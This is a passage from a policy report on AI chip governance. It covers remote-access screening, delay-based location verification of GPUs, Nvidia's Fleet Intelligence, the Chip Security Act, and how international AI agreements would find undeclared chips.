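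A customer who dislikes one country's checks can therefore look for a provider in another. Egan and Heim thought their scheme would need international agreement to work in the long run. The November rule avoids this problem for now by applying to American chips even when they are abroad, which is possible only because so few companies make them.

### Objections

The most common worry is privacy, because a customer's monthly chip-hours, like its chip purchases, could reveal what it is planning. Heim, Fist and colleagues respond that a scheme can use non-confidential information, such as the amount and type of computation, and that providers mostly have it already. This is persuasive for a rule that sends totals to a regulator. The November rule is more intrusive in one respect, because data centers must show their customer screening to the companies that sell them chips, which lets a seller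 such as Nvidia learn about its customers' customers. An independent auditor could confirm the screening results without revealing the names, if BIS accepted that as sufficient.

KYC costs money too, but not much per customer if it applies only to large ones. At about $50 an hour for eight B200s, a customer renting enough of them to exceed the 12 million limit would pay about $18 million a year. A thorough check costing $10,000 would add less than 0.1 percent to that. But a provider has to find out which small customers belong to companies from covered countries before it can add up their use, so it may end up checking people who rent a few chips for a weekend. Exempting a small amount of use per customer would help, with the provider watching for many small accounts that seem to act together.

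Besides paying for paperwork, some providers could lose their biggest customers. Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centers in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". If such companies cannot get licenses, they may have to scale back. Supporters of the rule would say that it is meant to cut off these customers.

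The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the Remote Access Security Act would hinder foreign adversaries but also limit innovation in the United States. Foreign customers might prefer providers that ask fewer questions, and Chinese developers denied Nvidia's chips might spend more on Chinese ones.

The first risk is small as long as the rule depends on which chip a provider uses, because a customer who moves from an American provider to a Malaysian one still faces the same questions if both use Nvidia chips. The second depends on supply. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies would get up to 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips in 2026, while demand was well above 5 million and could more than double in 2027. Chinese developers therefore cannot simply switch to domestic chips in the next year or two. If Chinese production catches up, they will be able to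 rent from providers that have no reason to answer BIS's questions, and the United States will lose the information it now gets about them from companies that rent them Nvidia chips.

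## Can a chip prove where it is?

Sales records, export licenses and customer checks depend on people telling the truth about where chips are. Location verification would get some evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself. The leading method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known place. It can confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but only if the chip is running and its owner has connected it to the checking system.

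### From a delay to a distance

The basic check has four steps:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and records how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

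The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the round-trip time, then:

maximum distance = signal speed × *t* ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second, because radio links can be faster than fiber. That raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

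Real replies take longer than the minimum, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its reply. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen.

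The method needs several servers because a circle of 750 km around Singapore also covers much of Malaysia and Indonesia. Each server's measurement gives a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Even under the best conditions, the result could hardly be more precise than about 20 km, according to an analysis cited in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in IEEE Spectrum. Twenty kilometers corresponds to only a fifth of a millisecond in fiber. The method can therefore show that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not that it has moved to a nearby data center.

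GPS is more precise outdoors, but its satellite signals are usually too weak to reach a chip inside a data center. A GPS receiver also works out its own position from the signals it receives, so whoever controls the machine can feed it false signals or change the position it reports.

### How good is the method?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment in September 2026. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay measurements, which they call ping-based verification, and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS all fell short on security, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, in *Should We Track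 AI Chips?*

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Officials would still need inspections to follow up on suspicious results, because they cannot tell from a late or missing reply what happened to the chip.

CSET thinks ping-based verification has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) are more optimistic in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They rate the effectiveness of ping-based verification as "high", the same as for on-site inspections, and note that it intrudes much less on the data center. They give the same rating to mail-in inspections, in which an auditor picks chips at random and asks the owner to send them back at short notice. CSET's doubts about mail-in inspections suggest that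 this rating is too high.

The servers themselves should be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, called delay-based schemes the most promising approach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. CSET describes the cost of a working system as "feasible but non-trivial", which seems more realistic because someone also has to keep records and investigate alarms.

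There seem to be no published results from a large trial of location verification. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centers. That shows the technology can work at scale, but Google controls the buildings and has no reason to fake a chip's location, so tracking a smuggler's chips would be much harder.

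### What does silence mean?

A chip cannot respond to a location check if it is in a warehouse, on a ship or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method gives little visibility before a chip is installed, which is when much diversion happens. US authorities have partly filled this gap by hiding physical tracking devices in chip shipments, but only in selected shipments under investigation, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

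A chip reporting from China would be an obvious lead, but smugglers have little reason to let their chips report at all. So officials would mostly see a list of chips that had stopped reporting or had never started. Many would be offline for innocent reasons, such as a broken part, a network fault or a building still waiting for power.

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 exported chips, of which smugglers have taken 1,000. If 5 percent of the others are silent on a given day for innocent reasons, officials would see 4,950 of those alongside the 1,000 smuggled chips, so only about one silent chip in six would be smuggled. If half of the legitimate chips still silent came back online each week, only about 310 of them would be silent after four weeks, and about three-quarters of the silent chips would then be smuggled ones. Waiting would make the list much more useful, but it would also give the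 smugglers a month before officials began pursuing the chips.

New chips are a bigger problem because a buyer may take months to install them. A regulator could set a deadline for a chip's first reply and inspect the boxes if no reply came by then. The officials who saw boxed chips at Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had no such deadline to enforce.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip, or for what. Location checks therefore help enforce the older rules on where chips may go, but do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

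### Which chip answered?

The distance calculation is useful only if the chip itself sends the reply. An owner could move the real chip and leave a substitute to answer, unless the reply proves which chip produced it. That proof normally comes from the chip's secret key, which has to stay inside the chip.

Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already have such keys for a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets a customer check that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. This check, called attestation, establishes the chip's identity but not its location, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out. Combining attestation with a timed reply establishes both identity and location. The startup Lucid Computing is developing certificates that would record where a particular chip was at a particular time, according to El Español.

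The keys may not be safe from a well-equipped owner. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose identifying a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units all try to increase a shared counter at the same time. The order in which the units succeed differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

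Before selling each chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many random starting numbers, or seeds, and record the answers. Later, the server would send the chip one of those seeds and compare its answer with the recorded one. The server would use each seed only once, so that an owner could not replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s that they rented online, with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. With so few chips, the true error rate for paired runs could still be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, a regulator checking 100,000 chips a day would get 1,500 errors. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and change temperature.

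Timing looks like the most serious obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the delays the location check has to measure. If the running time varied by just 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the chip's distance would be uncertain by 2,900 km at the speed of light in fiber, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel explain that inconsistent timing could hide a move, but they do not report how much the running time varied.

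Registration would also be slow. Daily checks for five years would use about 1,800 seeds. The test used eight runs to register each seed, and at that rate each chip would spend about 12 hours producing fingerprints before it could be sold. That might be acceptable for a $35,000 GPU, but registering enough seeds for hourly checks would take 12 days.

Another technique identifies hardware from the models trained on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the research group UnemploymentLabs found signs that developers had trained DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the chip has. Traces of the pattern remain in the trained model's weights. The technique doesn't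 need the chip owner's cooperation, but it works only on models whose weights are public, and it cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data center abroad.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely used system so far is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia (2026) describes as a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload, errors and software versions, and checks whether anyone has altered their firmware. It sends this information to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can inspect it.

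Nvidia's documentation describes all this as a way to keep GPUs healthy and predict failures, and does not mention smuggling. But in December 2025 a company official said the software could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. At the time, the tool was optional and Nvidia had demonstrated it only in private.

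Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and gradually began to require it. By early November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to new chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, the company announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software so that Nvidia could verify the identity and location of their hardware during BIS inspections. It also promised physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

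This was a considerable change for the company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The announcement came a day before Huang was due to meet congressional committees.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Even if all of them were B200s, which have a bit more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, they would amount to only about 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence now monitors.

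The new requirement should quickly raise coverage among neoclouds outside the United States, where it matters most because outsiders know least about these customers. But Nvidia has not said when it will take effect, what penalties will apply or exactly how auditors will check locations. Identification is also weaker for older chips. The software runs on the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it offers cryptographic attestation only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

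Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from selling chips and would suffer if its system exposed a large customer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. An independent party should also compare the chips that report with Nvidia's sales records, because the dashboard shows only GPUs that have been enrolled.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill six days later (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. In June, one of the sponsors proposed adding it to the annual defense bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

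Under that text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that the department names. It could take any of these forms:

- Inspectors could visit periodically to audit the chips or take inventory.
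- An American company, its subsidiary or another reliable organization could attest that it can account for all its chips. American companies would have to certify that they continuously control the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
- Landmark servers could check locations by ping, using secure software or firmware.
- The department could accept any other method that gives significant confidence.

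The bill therefore does not require every exported chip to answer pings. It explicitly allows requirements to differ by region and by company. The department could probably accept attestations from Amazon or Microsoft for their foreign data centers and demand pings or inspections from a less familiar company in a riskier country. This resembles CSET's advice to let companies try several methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one.

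The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It publishes proposed rules |
| 1 year | It issues final rules and requires a mechanism for covered chips |
| 2 years | It reports on possible improvements, and again in each of the next three years |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | It may require the improved mechanisms |

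The bill covers chips and computers under entry 3A090 and related entries of the export control list if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and all chips inside the United States. It also does not direct the department to require location features that need physical changes to hardware, so owners of older chips without suitable security functions would probably have to rely on inspections or attestations.

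A chip that has already been sold, such as a GPU running in a Malaysian data center since 2024, would not need a mechanism as long as it stayed with the same owner in the same country. If the owner sold it after the rules took effect, even to another Malaysian company, the sale could count as a transfer and trigger the requirement. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to verify the ownership and location of chips exported before the law.

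In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that the deadline for requiring a mechanism has grown from 180 days in the bill's first version to a year. The department could fix both problems by requiring surprise visits in its rules and acting before the deadline. Rehman's other complaint seems more important. The bill allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but does not require one. A ping showing that a chip is in Jakarta is useful only if somebody knows whether it is supposed to be there. CSET wants a single organization to keep track of every chip's intended location, even after resale.

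The duty to report problems also weakened between March and June. Under the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule must require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, whereas under the June text the rule only "may" require this.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, roughly the price of 350 data-center GPUs. The estimate does not include companies' spending.

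As of December 4, 2026, the bill was not law, but its prospects were good. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed on December 3 to include it in the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, but Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed only minimally.

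### Does the industry think it can be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

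Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and is recalling a private conversation. Nvidia's November 30 announcement makes it much more believable, since the company probably wouldn't require neoclouds to prove their locations with software that couldn't do it. The association still has a point about the lack of testing. Software that can locate a cooperative customer's chips may be much less effective when an owner tries to fake their location, and nobody has published a trial under those conditions.

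### Security and sovereignty

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking features could give hackers a new way to attack chips and could reveal the location of sensitive sites. It also argues that lawful companies would bear the costs while sophisticated smugglers carried on, and that owners could route location signals through other machines or switch them off.

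Routing a signed reply through another machine slows it down, so this cannot make a distant chip appear close. Switching the signal off does hide the chip's location, but officials may then come looking for it. Supporters think this risk would discourage some smugglers. Feldgoise told Marketplace (2025) that trackers "may make smugglers less likely to want to go down this route". CSET adds that nobody can know how much smuggling this would prevent.

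The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds to privacy concerns by saying that a ping reveals only a chip's approximate region, not the model it is training or the data it is processing. It adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect far more invasive information about their customers. This argument supports pings but is harder to apply to Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia a continuous record of how hard each GPU is working. A foreign company might reasonably accept a ping but refuse to share the rest. The bill would allow that, but Nvidia's new requirement may not.

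Foreign governments also worry that if a chip can report to an American server, that server might be able to control it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors, TechInformed reported. A few days later, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

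The Chip Security Act partly answers this concern by stating that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that might hinder a chip's operation. But a foreign buyer still has to trust that Congress will not require such features later, and that Nvidia's updates do only what the company says. Independent inspection of the software would help, as would a third party running the servers.

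John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. Buyers who dislike tracking might turn to chips from other countries. As with the remote-access rule, that risk depends on how quickly Chinese production catches up. The bill lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

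### Chips that stop without permission

If a location check shows that a chip is in the wrong place, someone still has to investigate and recover it, which is close to impossible once it is in China. Some researchers therefore want the chip to stop working if its owner cannot show that it is in an authorized place. *5G CATS* proposes adding a small security chip that would check location over the mobile phone network and could act against hardware in the wrong place.

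Offline licensing is a simpler idea. Each chip would come with a digital license covering a limited time or amount of computation. When it ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained a new one, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The owner could load the license from a file, so the chip would not need a permanent internet connection.

This would largely solve the problem of chips that don't respond to location checks, because a smuggled chip's license to run would eventually expire. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 stolen H100s with 90 days left on their licenses could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. With a full year left, they could exceed it.

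Licensing would also let whoever signs the licenses shut down another country's data centers, which Beijing says it fears. An error or a successful attack on the licensing system could disable thousands of chips in hospitals and banks as well as in AI laboratories. The Chip Security Act doesn't call for licensing, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and those licenses would be verified before a chip could connect.

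## What do proposed international agreements assume about chips nobody has declared?

Most of the measures described so far are American rules for American chips. An international agreement to limit AI development would have to cover every large cluster in every member country, including any that the country's government wanted to hide. Researchers who have drafted such agreements generally expect states to declare most of their chips and inspectors to find most of the rest. The lower an agreement's limits are, the less plausible it is that inspectors could find most of the undeclared chips.

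### Dividing up enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough hardware to break an agreement, somebody must be monitoring it. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- keeping monitored sites within the rules
- bringing newly made chips into monitored sites
- finding existing chips that are outside monitored sites

Declarations would put most existing chips under monitoring when a country joined. Searches would have to find whatever the declarations left out.

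Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found 15 kinds of policy for keeping monitored sites within the rules, 11 for new chips and only 8 for finding hidden ones. These counts depend on how one groups the policies. The neglect of hidden chips is clearer in two of the eight, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Both would ban training above a set amount of computation, but the comparison lists no policy in either for finding hidden hardware.

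The paper calls the compute threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As the threshold falls, smaller clusters can break the agreement, and more people can afford one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips would fail first, because nobody can shut down a site without knowing where it is, whereas the other tasks have a drastic fallback. Inspectors can have the power cut to a monitored site if they can't tell what it is doing, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make the chips if inspectors can't follow new ones.

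Koopmanschap and Barten are convincing about which task would fail first, but they may be too optimistic about the other two. They consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A government that wanted to break the agreement might refuse to cut the power. The Supermicro case also suggests that chips can leave a documented route without the paperwork showing it.

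### How low are the limits?

The strictest of the eight proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Rahman also work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

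The table compares this draft with Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, both of which would require licenses for large clusters. The last column assumes 40 percent utilization.

| Proposal | Size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a license | Size in H100s | Training run it would ban | Time for a cluster at the limit to complete a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
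| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | About 100 | 10^27 FLOP | About 800 years |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | About 1,000 | 10^27 FLOP | About 80 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate two years for their own limit because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. Their limit also covers memory, as Rahman recommends.

Satellite searches seem to work down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the evidence for even that is thin. That size is 10 times Aguirre's limit, 100 times Miotti's and more than 600 times the limit in the draft treaty. All three agreements would therefore cover many clusters that nobody could reliably find from outside.

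How much this matters depends on the training limit. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. It would need eight years to perform 10^27 and would have to stay hidden the whole time. The draft treaty therefore depends much more on finding hidden sites than the two proposals with higher training limits do.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 16 H100-equivalents will be hard to enforce. They think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a smaller cluster would take too long to complete a banned run, and partly because few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They rely on records and people to find the clusters that satellites miss.

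### Gathering the chips that already exist

Under the draft treaty, anyone with a cluster above the limit would have to declare it to their government. Each government would then send an international body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and any available serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records. Scher and colleagues expect the records to reveal some secret government projects too, because even classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels.

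That may be true of most purchases, but according to the paper, smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The plan therefore includes monitoring the black market and repair shops, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. Customs data like those C4ADS analyzed could help officials choose which routes to investigate. Officials would also interview people who build and maintain data centers, and inspect sites that use unusual amounts of electricity, including aluminum smelters.

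The plan starts with the largest clusters:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | When authorities should have registered it | Time it needs for a banned run, by the authors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Less than 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

Under the proposal's schedule, authorities would reach clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time those clusters could complete a banned training run. Most chips are in a few large sites, so they would come under monitoring quickly. But the treaty text gives states only 120 days to locate and gather every cluster above the limit, and on this schedule they would miss that deadline for many of the smallest ones.

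Large data centers could stay where they are, with added monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips into a larger monitored site, but would keep ownership and could use the chips remotely. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidize the owners' electricity. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

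People who reported hidden chips would get anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum for themselves and their families. Scher and colleagues also suggest financial rewards. They think whistleblowers are likely because states would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI.

If a report seemed credible, inspectors could demand access to the site within 24 hours, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve each of these "challenge inspections" by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Other members could treat a veto as evidence of a violation, but it would still give the owner time to move the chips.

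The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, although the council could change this limit. In the earlier example of a search among 30,000 candidate sites, the detector flagged 9 secret data centers and about 300 innocent ones. Checking them all at 20 inspections a year would take about 15 years. Inspectors would need much better leads than satellite images alone could provide.

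### What happens to small holdings?

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, as long as they did not connect them to other chips to exceed the limit, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and notice when someone was assembling a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few to remain outside known clusters once states have cataloged those clusters.

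The safety of this exemption depends on the number of small holdings, which nobody knows, and on whether their owners could train a model together. A thousand owners with 15 H100s each would have 15,000 in total. The treaty would forbid them from combining their chips, but inspectors would have no list of these owners.

### Why follow chips instead of looking for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart prefer chip tracking because the supply chain is narrow, training could be spread across many sites, and small sites use too little electricity to stand out. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Hundreds of data centers already had more power than that, and the US Navy's reactors can each supply tens of megawatts or more. Chips were also becoming about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year.

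Searching for data centers would also mean inspecting many that do no AI work. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to other work, and some data centers run governments' classified networks. AI has grown since then, but a search of smaller sites would still include many that do no AI work. Inspectors looking for chips instead would have less reason to enter buildings that contain no AI chips.

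These are good reasons to track chips from the factory. They apply less to chips that companies sold before tracking began, because officials would have to use old invoices to work out where those chips went. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and buildings.

### Would one search be enough?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, a country needs to be searched for hidden chips only when it joins the agreement. This works only if tracking is almost perfect. If the world total grew from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in 2026, losing track of 0.1 percent of the about 30 million sold that year would add 30,000 to the hidden stock. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's council cap production, which would reduce the number lost. They would also continue the search for secret projects indefinitely.

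Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth finding, despite the objection that new ones will soon vastly outnumber them. They say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Hidden chips do wear out. If 9 percent of them fail each year, as in the earlier estimate, the stock halves in a little over seven years. Chips in storage might last longer. Meanwhile, better training methods make the survivors more useful:

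capability after *t* years = initial capability × (*s* × *g*)^*t*

Here *s* is the share of chips that survive each year, and *g* is the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. If *s* is 0.91 and *g* is 3, the estimate that both Scher and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart use, the hidden chips' capability grows 2.7-fold a year. After three years, about 7,500 of 10,000 hidden H100s would still work, but they could do what would have required about 200,000 H100s at the start.

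The danger from a fixed hidden stock of chips shrinks only if training efficiency improves by less than about 10 percent a year (*g* below about 1.1). Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make AI more capable or undermine the treaty's checks, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They hope to enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment, since they estimate that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 of them. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice, and one discovery could be enough to make old hidden chips dangerous.

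Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would use an agreement to monitor the most advanced AI and give governments time to prepare defenses before the same abilities become widely available. They do not expect it to prevent violations indefinitely. This makes an imperfect search more acceptable, because hidden chips need to stay harmless only until defenses are ready. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than any defense.

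### How much undeclared hardware could an agreement tolerate?

None of these proposals gives a figure for how many undeclared chips would be acceptable, but we can estimate a rough one from their training limits. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. Dividing an agreement's training limit by this number gives the number of hidden H100s that could complete a banned run in a year. The last column shows how many could train an equally capable model three years later if training efficiency tripled every year.

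| Training limit | H100s that could reach it in a year | H100s that could match the same model three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 80 | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 800 | 30 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | 80,000 | 3,000 |

The 750,000 H100-equivalents that might stay hidden under the AI Futures Project's forecast are more than nine times the table's figure for even the highest training limit. The agreement could still succeed if those chips were scattered among many owners who didn't want to work together, but it could easily fail if one government controlled a large share of them.

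Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. They accept that smaller projects could escape detection, partly because checking for them would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. A cheating state could also combine a small hidden cluster with unreported work at a declared data center, so they suggest halving the number of chips each check is designed to detect. If an agreement is meant to catch projects using 10,000 chips, inspectors would look for hidden clusters of 5,000 and for unexplained use of 5,000 chips at declared sites.

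Other proposals would tolerate less undeclared computing power. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that training across many sites will become nearly as efficient as training at one and that training methods will improve quickly, so even small data centers need checks. They still think states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. For older chips without security features, they propose sealed enclosures with trusted equipment at the boundary to check what goes in and out. This would make older chips much easier to include in an agreement, but only after someone had found or declared them.

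### What arms control shows about incomplete declarations

Arms-control treaties often begin with declarations, many of which inspectors have been able to check. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START I treaty, then carried out hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and thousands of seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for governing AI.

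The record for undeclared sites is less encouraging. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Such intelligence helped it uncover Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, even though its incomplete declaration had been detected.

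Undeclared chips would probably be harder to find than undeclared nuclear sites. There are millions of chips, ordinary companies buy them for lawful purposes, and a hundred of them fit into a shipping container. But very few factories can make them, and a large AI project needs many staff, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. They warn that staff will become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over more of the work.

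The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin by covering only clusters of at least 10,000 H100s, then lower that limit as detection improved. Scher and colleagues consider registering clusters in stages, but note that this would give states more time to hide chips. If they are right about how little computation is dangerous, a limit high enough for inspectors to enforce would leave out many dangerous clusters.

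### Objections and replies

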